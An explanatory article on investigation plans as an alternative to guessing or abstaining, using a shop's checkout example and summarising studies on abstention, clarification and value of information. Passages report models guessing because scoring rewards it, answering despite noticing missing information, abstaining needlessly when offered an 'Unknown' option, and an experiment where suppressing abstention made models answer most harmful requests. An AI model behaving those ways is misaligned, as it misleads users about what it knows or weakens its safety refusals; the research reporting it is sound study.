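# Investigation plans: what an AI model can offer when it does not know the answer

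## Answering, declining and proposing how to find out

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes receives a question it cannot answer reliably. It may lack a fact, or the question may leave out something essential. Researchers have mostly considered two replies. The model can guess, or it can decline because it does not know, which is known as abstention. A third reply is an investigation plan, which sets out the work that would settle the question. Few researchers have tested models on the whole of that behaviour, so most of the evidence comes from studies of related behaviours, such as abstention and asking clarifying questions, and applies only partly to investigation plans.

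Suppose an online shop usually takes about 500 orders a week. One week, the owner launches a new checkout page and changes the tool that tracks sales. Recorded orders fall 8% that week, to 460. The owner asks a model whether the new page caused the drop and whether to withdraw the page.

A model that guesses might reply that the new page is probably putting customers off and that the old one should come back. That sounds sensible, and it may even be right, but nothing in the question favours it over the possibility that the new tool is failing to count some orders. A model that abstains replies that it cannot tell from this information. This is true, and the owner still has to decide about the page. A short investigation plan might run like this:

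> We can't tell from these figures yet whether the page is losing sales, because the page and the tracking tool changed in the same week. The new tool may be missing some sales, or the week may simply have been slow. I suggest first comparing the two weeks using the payment provider's count of completed payments, which doesn't pass through the tracking tool. This takes about half an hour. If payments held steady, the tool is missing orders, so I'd keep the page and have the tool fixed, with no further checks. If payments fell too, the loss is real, and I'd spend another hour looking at failed payments by type of phone and browser. A cluster of new failures on one device points to a fault in the page, in which case I'd withdraw it until someone repairs it. If failures look the same as before, I'd count payments again after two more weeks and decide then. For now, I'd keep the page. The chance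 that it is losing real sales is about 30%.

### The parts of a plan

An investigation plan is a reply that sets out what is unknown, the steps that would settle it, what each result would imply, and the resources the steps would take. A complete plan also includes the rival answers, a condition for stopping, and a provisional answer.

The unknown in the shop case is whether the page actually reduced sales. This question is narrower than why sales fell, and the owner's decision depends on it. The rival answers should include mundane ones, such as random variation. If customers order independently of one another, a shop that averages 500 orders a week will see a drop of 40 or more from one week to the next about one time in ten, even if nothing is wrong.

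A plan's value depends mostly on its discriminating steps, meaning steps whose possible results would favour different answers. Many sensible-sounding steps don't discriminate. For example, the owner could watch the tracking tool for another week, but the figures would stay low whether the page or the tool was at fault. The prompts in *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), a paper on AI exploration by forming and testing explanations, require a model to list, before each step an agent takes, which of the current rival explanations the step would tell apart. If there are none, the model must name a concrete step that would do better. It must also flag a step as redundant if the record already shows what the step would produce.

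A plan should state in advance what each result would mean, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. Another prompt in *ULTRADISCOVERY* warns that a step cannot rule out an explanation that predicted nothing about its result. For example, the shop's payment failure rate would rise if a fault in the page blocked payments, but not if a confusing page made customers leave before trying to pay. An unchanged failure rate therefore does not rule out a confusing page.

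The time each step takes matters because the most rigorous step is often the wrong one to start with. The textbook way to judge a checkout page is to show half the customers the old version and the other half the new one. To detect an 8% difference in orders with the usual statistical safeguards, the shop would need roughly 2,500 orders on each page, which would take ten weeks at 500 orders a week. Checking the payment provider's records takes half an hour. Whether a step is worth the time depends on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. By the same reasoning, the owner can stop checking the page after finding that payments held steady, because further checks would take time and change nothing.

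The last part is the provisional answer, which gives the model's best current answer and its confidence. In this case, the model recommends keeping the page for now and gives a 30% chance that the page is doing harm. That number is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about three in ten of the claims it gives a 30% chance should turn out to be true.

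### Replies that resemble a plan

A clarifying question asks for something the user already knows. For example, the owner can immediately answer "Did you also raise prices that week?" But the owner does not know whether the tracking tool is dropping orders, so asking them will not reveal it.

Sometimes a clarifying question is enough. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its first analysis of the replies, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that several chatbots presented rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Asking where the user lived would have fixed that. But models can also wrongly attribute their uncertainty to the user's wording. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all now old, on 650 cases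 in which a model lacked a document, lacked the ability, or faced an ambiguous query, and had to say which. The best model got 55% right, and the most common mistake was attributing the problem to the wording. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous queries but only 19% of the missing-document cases. In one example, the user wants the best yoga class in New York, but the model has an irrelevant document about classes in London, so it asks whether the user meant London.

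A hedged answer such as "The page might be responsible, though tracking changes and seasonal factors can also play a part" leaves the cause uncertain and gives the owner no way to choose between the explanations. Stock advice to consult an expert has a similar gap. "Ask a web analyst" becomes a step in a plan only when it includes what the analyst should look at and what the owner should do about each finding.

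A safety refusal can look just like an abstention, but a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the answer. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two by the reason for declining: a safety refusal responds to the harm an answer could do, whereas abstention arises from uncertainty, insufficient evidence or an invalid premise. An investigation plan can replace an abstention but not a safety refusal, since directions for finding out how to make a poison are not much better than the recipe.

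Abstaining when unsure and refusing harmful requests are linked inside the models. Lim and colleagues altered the internal activity of three open models to suppress abstention. They used only harmless questions to find the alteration, yet the altered models answered between 72% and 100% of a set of harmful requests. Ordinary training may not have the same effect, but a developer who trains a model to say "I don't know" less often, even to get plans instead, has reason to retest its safety refusals.

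Existing measurements mostly count plans as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as any response that refrains from directly answering the question. The definition excludes refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright, but includes caveats, partial answers and remarks on what makes a question unanswerable. An LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, read each question and reply and returned "yes" or "no" for abstention. Its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Because the judge only marks whether a model abstained, a careful plan and a bare "I don't know" receive the same mark. A high abstention score therefore shows that a model holds back when it should, but not whether its replies are useful.

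### Why models guess

Part of the explanation is how a model first learns language, by predicting text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that this stage produces some false statements even when the training text contains no errors. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A leading open model was asked three times for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

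Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking works against this. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from "I don't know". A guess never scores below a blank, so the best strategy for a high score is never to abstain, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong marking with no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model marks replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggested that an admission of ignorance might score below a fair reply containing made-up facts.

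Scoring by accuracy alone can rank a model that rarely abstains above one that makes fewer errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

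Reinforcement learning builds the same incentive into the model. The model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that if only success is rewarded, a long shot always beats a safe fallback. An investigation plan then scores no better than a blank answer. If the marking key for the shop question reads "the tracking tool", a reply that guesses the tool scores one, while a plan that would lead the owner to it within half an hour scores zero.

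This may be why models trained to reason at length before answering did badly in *AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 datasets and 20 models. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were developed from, and found that abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy, but abstention stayed flat or fell. The reasoning often contained doubts, but the models still gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that the training rewards definite answers, though they did not test this directly.

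Newer results are mostly consistent with this. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters, and all of them abstained less reliably than human participants. As a group, they were also worse at abstaining, relative to answering, than their non-reasoning versions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) included closed commercial models in its tests, and abstention rates on questions missing essential information ranged from 18.6% to 41.4%. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 abstained less on instructions for robots as its reasoning setting went up. The shop question is similar to these tasks because it has an answer that the information given does not contain.

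At the end of 2026, results on plain factual recall are more varied. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts declined questions as zero. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found the lowest rate, 28%, in Claude 4.5 Haiku, while the most accurate models tended to guess. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which uses a somewhat harder set of questions, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4%, so constant guessing is not inherent in the technology. But the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of the questions right for a net score of 67, which implies wrong answers on about 12%, more than half of the questions it did not get right. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model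 is useful, because a model can reach one by declining nearly everything. This is probably how a model with only 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

### Is a third reply worth having?

Liu and colleagues argue that a model should stop at "I don't know" only when nobody can answer the question, such as what the weather will be in 2050. If the question has an answer, they want the model to work out why it is uncertain and deal with the cause by looking something up, reasoning further or asking the user. Their proposal also implies that a model should look up a missing fact itself if it can, rather than offer a plan. For example, a model with access to the shop's payment account should count the payments. A plan is the right reply when the next step needs access, time, money or permission that the model does not have.

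Models often seem able to identify what information is missing, which is the first thing a plan needs. Tsvilodub and colleagues examined their models' written reasoning on unanswerable questions and found that identifying the missing information took at most about the first quarter of it. The models then kept reasoning, and in many cases answered anyway. Their reasoning may therefore already contain much of what a plan needs to say about the unknown, even when their answers don't use it. The experiments did not test whether the same models could go on to choose good steps for finding out.

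Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy". They mention hedging, omitting details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty, but do not discuss investigation plans.

The main objection is that a plan can be a polished way of not answering. The owner asked whether to withdraw a page and received a list of tasks. If the model could have answered, the plan wastes the owner's time while looking more diligent than an honest "I don't know". Graders may miss this because a plan is nearly always longer than an answer, and LLM judges tend to favour longer responses even when those contain errors, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

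Training could make the problem worse. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to cross a maze, with full reward for reaching the goal and 0.4 of that for retreating to an easy safe square. Under two standard training methods, the network soon retreated every time, even though every maze had a route to the goal. They found a training objective that avoids this. On competition mathematics, where the fallback was "I don't know", it cut a language model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% while lowering its success rate by 3.1 percentage points. These experiments did not reward plans, but a plan that earns partial credit is also a fallback, and it is much harder to recognise as empty than "I don't know".

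The objection is a good one, and it is the reason for defining a plan so strictly. "Review your analytics, gather customer feedback and consider seasonal trends" looks like a plan, but it contains no rival answers and no result that would change what the owner does. A grader can check for both with a rubric, a list of separate criteria for marking a reply. For the shop, one criterion might be that the first step uses a record independent of the new tracking tool. Requiring a provisional answer is the more direct safeguard. A model that has to write "keep the page, 30% chance that it is doing harm" has answered the owner's question, and anyone can judge that answer once the payment records are in.

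## Working out what is missing

A plan can have every part it needs and still address the wrong problem. If the model in the shop example decides the owner's question was unclear, it will ask what the owner meant, and nobody will check the payment records. The right first step depends on what is missing, and there are roughly five possibilities.

| What is missing | Example from the shop | What to do |
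|---|---|---|
| A fact that someone has already recorded | How many payments the provider completed each week | Look it up |
| Part of the request | Whether the owner cares about the number of orders or about revenue | Ask the user |
| The ability to work out the answer | The model has the payment logs but cannot analyse them correctly | Reason for longer, or pass the problem to a stronger model or an expert |
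| Evidence that nobody has yet | How the old and new pages would sell side by side | Run a test or take a measurement |
| Any way of settling the question | Whether one particular visitor who left would have bought from the old page | Say so |

Plans matter most when someone has to produce new evidence, but the main tests of how models work out what is missing don't cover this case. Some questions that nobody can answer today will be easy to answer later. For example, no one knows how many orders a shop will get next month, but a model can indicate when the figures will be available.

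When a request leaves something out, the model can sometimes give a conditional answer instead of asking. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), which trains models on problems with a missing premise, also treats such an answer as useful. In the shop example, the model could say what to do if the owner cares about orders and what to do if the owner cares about revenue. This works when there are only a few possibilities, and it saves the user a round of questions.

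### Identifying the kind of gap

Liu and colleagues built their 2025 test, ConfuseBench, from five existing question collections and created most of the gaps on purpose. For a missing fact, they removed some of the documents a model needed to answer correctly. For an unclear request, they mostly had GPT-4o delete details from a clear question, and they kept the cases a model could answer only after a clarification. If a model failed even with all the right documents, they counted the problem as too hard for it. Each model then had to choose whether to search for documents, ask the user or reason step by step.

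The best score, Qwen2.5-72B's 55%, is now out of date, but the errors matter for plans because they leaned towards calling clear queries ambiguous. Ambiguous queries made up 250 of the 650 cases, so a model that called every query ambiguous would have scored 38%. Llama-3-70B nearly did this, recognising 97% of the ambiguous queries but only 2% of the problems that were too hard for it, and it scored 41% overall. GPT-4o scored 49%, and when it called a query ambiguous, it was right only 41% of the time. A plan based on this mistake would start by asking the owner to explain a question that was already clear.

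Liu and colleagues got better results by having the model first write an inquiry, the question it most needs answered, and then classify the gap from it. An inquiry usually covers only part of the original question, so it should be easier to judge. If it has one factual answer, the model should search for it. If several answers would fit, only the user can say which is right. If the inquiry just repeats the original question, the model has not identified what is missing and needs to reason further.

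For difficult cases, the researchers added a check for whether an inquiry has only one answer. They give the model an answer and ask for a different one. If the inquiry is "Which city are you referring to?" and the given answer is "New York", the model can easily suggest London. If the inquiry is about which yoga classes exist in New York, the model will probably repeat the given answer because it doesn't know another. The full method raised GPT-4o's score from 49% to 61%, Llama-3-70B's from 41% to 55% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 55% to 60%. For GPT-4o and Llama, most of the gain came from writing the inquiry rather than from the one-answer check.

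The same method would help with the shop. "How many payments did the provider complete each week?" has one answer, so someone should look it up. "Do you care about orders or revenue?" has two possible answers, so the model should ask. "Which page sells more when customers are split between them?" also has one answer, but no search will find it because nobody has run the test. A model writing a plan therefore also has to work out whether the answer exists yet and who has it, which ConfuseBench leaves out.

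Low confidence alone is not a reliable signal for when to write a plan, because a confidence score does not show what kind of gap exists and can miss the gap altogether. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 ways of measuring a model's uncertainty on 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. Measured uncertainty rose when several answers were acceptable, because the models spread their probability across good answers. When a detail was missing, measured uncertainty was lower than it was for wrong answers, because the models settled on one interpretation and answered consistently. A system that offers plans only at low confidence would therefore answer many unclear requests as if nothing were missing.

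The content of several sampled answers is more informative than a single score. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, had models read ten of their own answers to a question before replying. The model was supposed to abstain if the answers contradicted each other on the facts, and to ask the user if they reflected different interpretations. All six models became more accurate on the questions they did answer, but they still had trouble telling whether to ask or abstain.

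Asking the user to clarify a question helps only if the model can use the reply. When Baan and colleagues replaced ambiguous questions with clear versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59% to 69%, while Qwen3-8B's stayed at about 33%. The smaller model often lacked the necessary fact, whichever meaning the user intended. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found a similar pattern in two older models. Clarification reduced uncertainty most when the paper's method had attributed the uncertainty to an ambiguous question, and least when the method had attributed it to a gap in knowledge.

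### Ambiguity that depends on the model

Whether a model should ask about an unclear question also depends on what it knows. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use "world ambiguity" for the number of valid answers to a question and "model ambiguity" for the number of those answers that a particular model can give. A model that knows both films should ask which one the user means, but one that knows only the 2016 film has no second answer to offer.

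Their method, CircleClar, estimates which valid answers a model knows by going from an answer to a clarified question and back again:

1. Ask the model six times to list every answer that could be right, and merge the answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only this answer fits, without giving it away. For Sterling Holloway, the rewritten question might be "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?"
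3. Put each rewritten question to the same model ten times. Keep the original answer if it is the most common reply and comes back at least six times.
4. Abstain if no answers are left, answer if there is one, and ask the user if there are two or more.

An invented answer is less likely to pass the check, because the model has no real film to connect it to and tends to give a different name when asked again. But the check takes a lot of computation. A question with three candidate answers needs 39 calls to the model, plus those to merge and compare answers.

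Tang and colleagues tested four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5. CircleClar chose the right action most often in most comparisons, on a measure that gives equal weight to answering, asking and abstaining. Telling a model the rule in step 4 gave little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask, answer or abstain. Baan and colleagues' method mostly did little better than always choosing the same action. CircleClar's advantage was less clear for GPT-5.5, the strongest model. On 100 carefully checked questions, an older method was better at recovering the set of answers GPT-5.5 knew, scoring 78 out of 100 compared with 69 for CircleClar.

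These results depend on the researchers' definition of the right action, and that definition is a poor fit for plans. If a model knows only the 2016 film, "Scarlett Johansson" counts as the right reply, even if the user is asking about the 1967 film. But if the model knows that an earlier film exists and doesn't know who was in it, a better reply would give the 2016 answer and suggest checking the 1967 cast list. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out interpretations that a model recognises but can't answer. They also note that a false belief can pass the check if the model holds it consistently. When CircleClar abstains, it doesn't indicate whether to look something up, run a test or give up.

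### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Working out what is missing helps only if the model acts on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* examined the reasoning of two open models on questions that lacked essential information. The models noticed the problem in 45% and 53% of cases but abstained in only 19% and 21%. When they noticed that something was missing, they still answered about six times in ten.

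Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a larger difference in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered, and asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Some of the apparent recognition may be a habit of calling questions ambiguous, since most of the models were noticeably worse at recognising clear ones. Giving the models relevant documents made them ask even less often, so a model should probably check that it understands the request before it starts searching.

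Models that act on a user's behalf can have the same problem. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) hid task details from models, including in a simulated online shop. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged that requirements were missing in 920 of the 960 ordinary shopping actions it took, but a language model judged that all 920 still depended on the missing details. The 960 actions exclude replies in which DeepSeek asked about the task, so they do not show how often it went ahead without asking.

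The resulting work can look sound. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They began by comparing 176 pairs of queries from three junior researchers to see what people initially leave out. In 45% of the pairs, the first query lacked a limit such as a period or population, and in 37% it lacked the right technical term. The team then removed this kind of information from standard test questions.

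Leaving out even one of these details made the reports cover significantly less of what the user needed, though the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before. The agents often filled the gap with assumptions from their training instead of asking. A plan could fail in the same way, with sensible steps and realistic costs for a question the user never asked. Checking each step would not reveal the mistake, so the model should state its interpretation of the question at the start of the plan.

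Getting models to act on what they notice seems easier than getting them to notice more. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap*, two models were told to check for missing information before solving the problem. Both then abstained in more than 90% of the cases where they noticed a gap, up from about 40%, but one model still missed the gap in 44% of cases and the other in 27%. Training them to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it raised abstention after noticing to over 99%, but lowered accuracy on complete questions by four to five percentage points. For plans, the simple remedy is to require the model to state what is missing before anything else.

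### Underestimating the gap

A model may notice that information is missing but misjudge how much. Suppose a player has to guess which swimming animal someone is thinking of, and the options are a shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle. If it is a shark, asking whether it has gills is enough to identify it. To be sure of identifying any of the four, though, the player may also need to know whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of missing facts as sufficient if learning them would determine the answer, whatever they turned out to be.

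They built 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, and tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On logic problems with two missing facts, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling the models the right number helped them only a little in choosing which facts to ask for. In the interactive tests, the models often stopped asking before they had enough information. The models answered the logic problems correctly when they received all the missing facts, so reasoning was not the obstacle. In an earlier test, *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) found that models had trouble choosing the right question even when only one fact was missing.

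In the shop example, a model that underestimated the gap might write, "Check the payment provider's records. If payments fell too, withdraw the page." The first step is good, and the model explains what the result would mean, but the plan stops too early. Payments would also fall in a slow week, so the owner might withdraw a page that works. One way to catch this mistake is to check, for each possible result, whether a rival explanation would still fit.

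The order of the steps matters too. Huang and colleagues based some of their medical problems on diagnostic guidelines, in which an early finding determines which tests are relevant next. Asking in the wrong order reduced accuracy, even when the models eventually got all the information they needed. However, the benchmark supplies both symptoms and test results on request, so it doesn't test whether a model knows that a patient can describe a pain immediately, while a scan takes time and money.

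### When the prompt produces the "unknown"

Models can also report that information is missing when it isn't. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested three small commercial models on 1,000 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described its use of the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

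The researchers then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that the abstentions reflected a bias and not inability. But guessing would get 50% right, so a model could score 66% by solving about a third of the questions and guessing the rest. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been justified, although a third is still a lot of questions to abstain on unnecessarily.

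When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had abstained, the responses attributed it to the question in at least 94.6% of cases. This resembles the bias in ConfuseBench, and it makes a model's own account of why it can't answer weak evidence of what is actually missing. But adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference, and the problem shrank with model size in one family of open models.

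No one has tested whether giving the model the option of an investigation plan has the same effect, but it plausibly could. A prompt that says "if you are unsure, propose an investigation" may produce plans for questions the model could have answered, each with a confident explanation of why the answer isn't available. A developer can check for this by asking the model the same questions with and without the instruction and counting how many correct answers are replaced by plans.

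## Deciding whether finding out is worth the cost

Collecting missing evidence can be a waste of time. A model should propose an investigation only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the work and the delay. Otherwise, the user is better off acting on the provisional answer.

The expected improvement is the value of information. To calculate it, start with V(now), the expected value of the best choice on current evidence. Then take each result r that a check could give, and work out V(r), the expected value of whatever choice would be best after that result. Weight each V(r) by P(r), the probability of getting that result, add them up, and subtract V(now):

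> Value of information = Σ P(r) × V(r) − V(now)

If the same choice would be best after every result, the two parts are equal and the check is worth nothing, even if its results are interesting.

This value has two standard measures, both from the 1960s. As *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer used the increase in expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person deciding. Ronald Howard used the most that person should pay for the information. The two measures rank checks in the same order for someone who cares only about the average amount of money, but they can disagree for someone who dislikes risk when the checks belong to different decisions. In the paper's example, one department can do nothing or take a bet with equal chances of winning and losing $1,000. Another can take a sure $1,000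 or a bet with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. At some levels of caution, learning the first bet's outcome in advance adds more expected utility, but learning the second's is worth more money. A model that compares investigations for several decisions should therefore give their value in money.

### The shop's decision in numbers

Suppose the shop owner takes the first step of the plan and finds that completed payments fell too. That rules out the tracking tool as the explanation, and the model raises its estimate of the chance that the new page is to blame from 30% to 60%. The main rival explanation is weak demand. Over the next six months, keeping a bad page would cost £10,000 in lost sales, while withdrawing a good one would cost £8,000, because it would have sold more than the old page.

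The expected loss is £6,000 (60% of £10,000) if the owner keeps the page and £3,200 (40% of £8,000) if the owner withdraws it. Without more evidence, the owner should withdraw the page.

A web analyst offers to examine the failed payments and say whether the page is at fault. The analyst is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. If the owner follows the verdict, there is a 6% chance that the page is bad and the analyst clears it, which costs £10,000, and a 4% chance that the page is good and the analyst blames it, which costs £8,000. The expected loss falls from £3,200 to £920 (£600 plus £320), so the check is worth £2,280. If the analyst charges £1,000, the owner should accept.

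The value depends heavily on how likely the page is to be at fault:

| Chance the page is at fault | Expected loss if kept | Expected loss if withdrawn | Expected loss after the check, before the fee | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1,000 | £7,200 | £820 | £180 |
| 30% | £3,000 | £5,600 | £860 | £2,140 |
| 45% | £4,500 | £4,400 | £890 | £3,510 |
| 60% | £6,000 | £3,200 | £920 | £2,280 |
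| 97% | £9,700 | £240 | £240 | £0 |

The check is worth most when the chance is near 44%, where keeping and withdrawing the page have the same expected loss. At a fee of £1,000, the check is worth buying only if the chance is between about 18% and 76%. At £2,000, the range shrinks to between 29% and 63%.

If the chance that the page was at fault is already 97%, the check is worth nothing, even if it is free. If the analyst cleared the page, that chance would still be 78%, and the owner should withdraw the page at anything above 44%. The check is still a discriminating step, because its results favour different answers. But neither result would change what the owner does, so the check doesn't belong in the plan.

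Delay can cost more than the work itself. The most rigorous test, showing each page to half the customers, would take about ten weeks. If losses build up evenly over the six months, showing half the customers the worse page for that long would have an expected cost of about £1,770. Knowing the truth immediately would be worth £3,200. After subtracting the cost of the delay, even a test that was never wrong would be worth only about £1,430 before setup costs, compared with £2,280 for the analyst's quicker but less reliable check.

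### Gathering evidence as a third option

Statisticians and doctors had theories of when to gather more evidence long before language models existed. One theory began with a wartime complaint, which Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. The US Navy was comparing two projectile designs. The standard method was to fix the number of paired firings in advance, say 1,000, and judge the designs at the end. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was better, and that firing the rest would be wasteful. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

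In Wald's method, the investigator has three choices after every observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make another observation. Sampling continues until the likelihood ratio is high enough or low enough to decide. This ratio measures how much more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other. The investigator chooses the acceptable risk of each kind of error, and those risks set the stopping points (Wald, 1945, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*). The method takes considerably fewer observations on average than a test with a fixed sample size, according to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Sequential analysis*.

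Coleman's version starts from costs instead. At each point, the investigator compares the expected loss from accepting, the expected loss from rejecting, and the cost of one more observation plus the expected loss from continuing sensibly after it, then chooses the option with the smallest total. This rule produces two cut-offs, and the investigator keeps sampling while the evidence falls between them.

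In the shop example, the odds that the page is at fault start at 3 to 2. The analyst is nine times as likely to blame a bad page as a good one, so a verdict against the page multiplies the odds by nine, and a verdict in its favour divides them by nine. The chance that the page is at fault becomes either 93% or 14%. Both are outside the range in which another £1,000 check would be worth buying, so the owner should stop after one check, whatever the verdict, and the plan can give that as its stopping condition.

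Medicine has a similar theory. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment's benefits and risks. A dangerous test is worth using over a narrower range of probabilities, just as a more expensive analyst is. If withdrawing the page is the treatment, the shop's two thresholds are 18% and 76%.

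Both theories need the possible answers, their probabilities, the losses and the reliability of the test as inputs. When someone asks a chatbot about a checkout page, the model usually has to estimate all of these.

### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models make these estimates to decide whether to ask the user another question. They studied clarifying questions, but the calculation would be the same for a test or a search. The designer of the system supplies the possible answers, the value of getting each one right and the cost of a question. The model then does the following:

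1. Give a probability for each possible answer.
2. Write a few questions with a fixed set of replies, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, predict the reply under each possible answer, which gives the probability of each reply.
4. Imagine receiving each reply, estimate the probabilities again, and find the best action.
5. Subtract the value of acting now and the cost of the question. Ask the best question if the remainder is positive, and otherwise act.

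After each real reply, the process starts again, up to a maximum number of questions.

They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, in four domains. In the first, the model guessed an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1. In the second, it diagnosed one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In the third, it chose a flight for a user whose preferences it had to infer from five earlier choices. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt" without a colour or size.

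The main alternative was a confidence threshold, where the model keeps asking until its stated confidence reaches a set level. A threshold ignores what is at stake. In one animal game, the model had the right answer, an alpaca, after eight questions but was only 55% confident. The value-of-information method stopped there, while a 90% threshold would have kept the model asking until question 17. In one diagnosis task, the model was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. The threshold would have ended the questioning there, but the value-of-information method continued because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and the model found the right diagnosis after question 13.

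A threshold can be tuned, but the best setting changes with the task and the penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues tried several settings for each rival method and report that their own, without tuning, matched or beat the best setting in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1 and a low penalty per question, it scored 14.14 on the combined animal and medical games, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold. However, a fixed allowance of up to 20 questions scored 14.40, so the count of 18 seems to treat narrow defeats as matches. The advantage was clearer when the penalty was five times as large. The method then scored 9.07, compared with 7.84 for the best threshold and 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions.

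The method did worse at the highest costs. With Gemini, it scored below a tuned threshold when each question cost 0.10, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than asking nothing. The method asks only when it expects a question's benefit to exceed its cost, so this should not have happened on average if the model's estimates had been right. Gemini probably overestimated how much the replies would help.

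*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to cases without a fixed list of answers. Its system, REVOIR, has a model propose several interpretations of a request and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to each candidate question and estimates how much that reply would improve the final answer. The user can set how much the effort of reading and answering a question counts against asking it.

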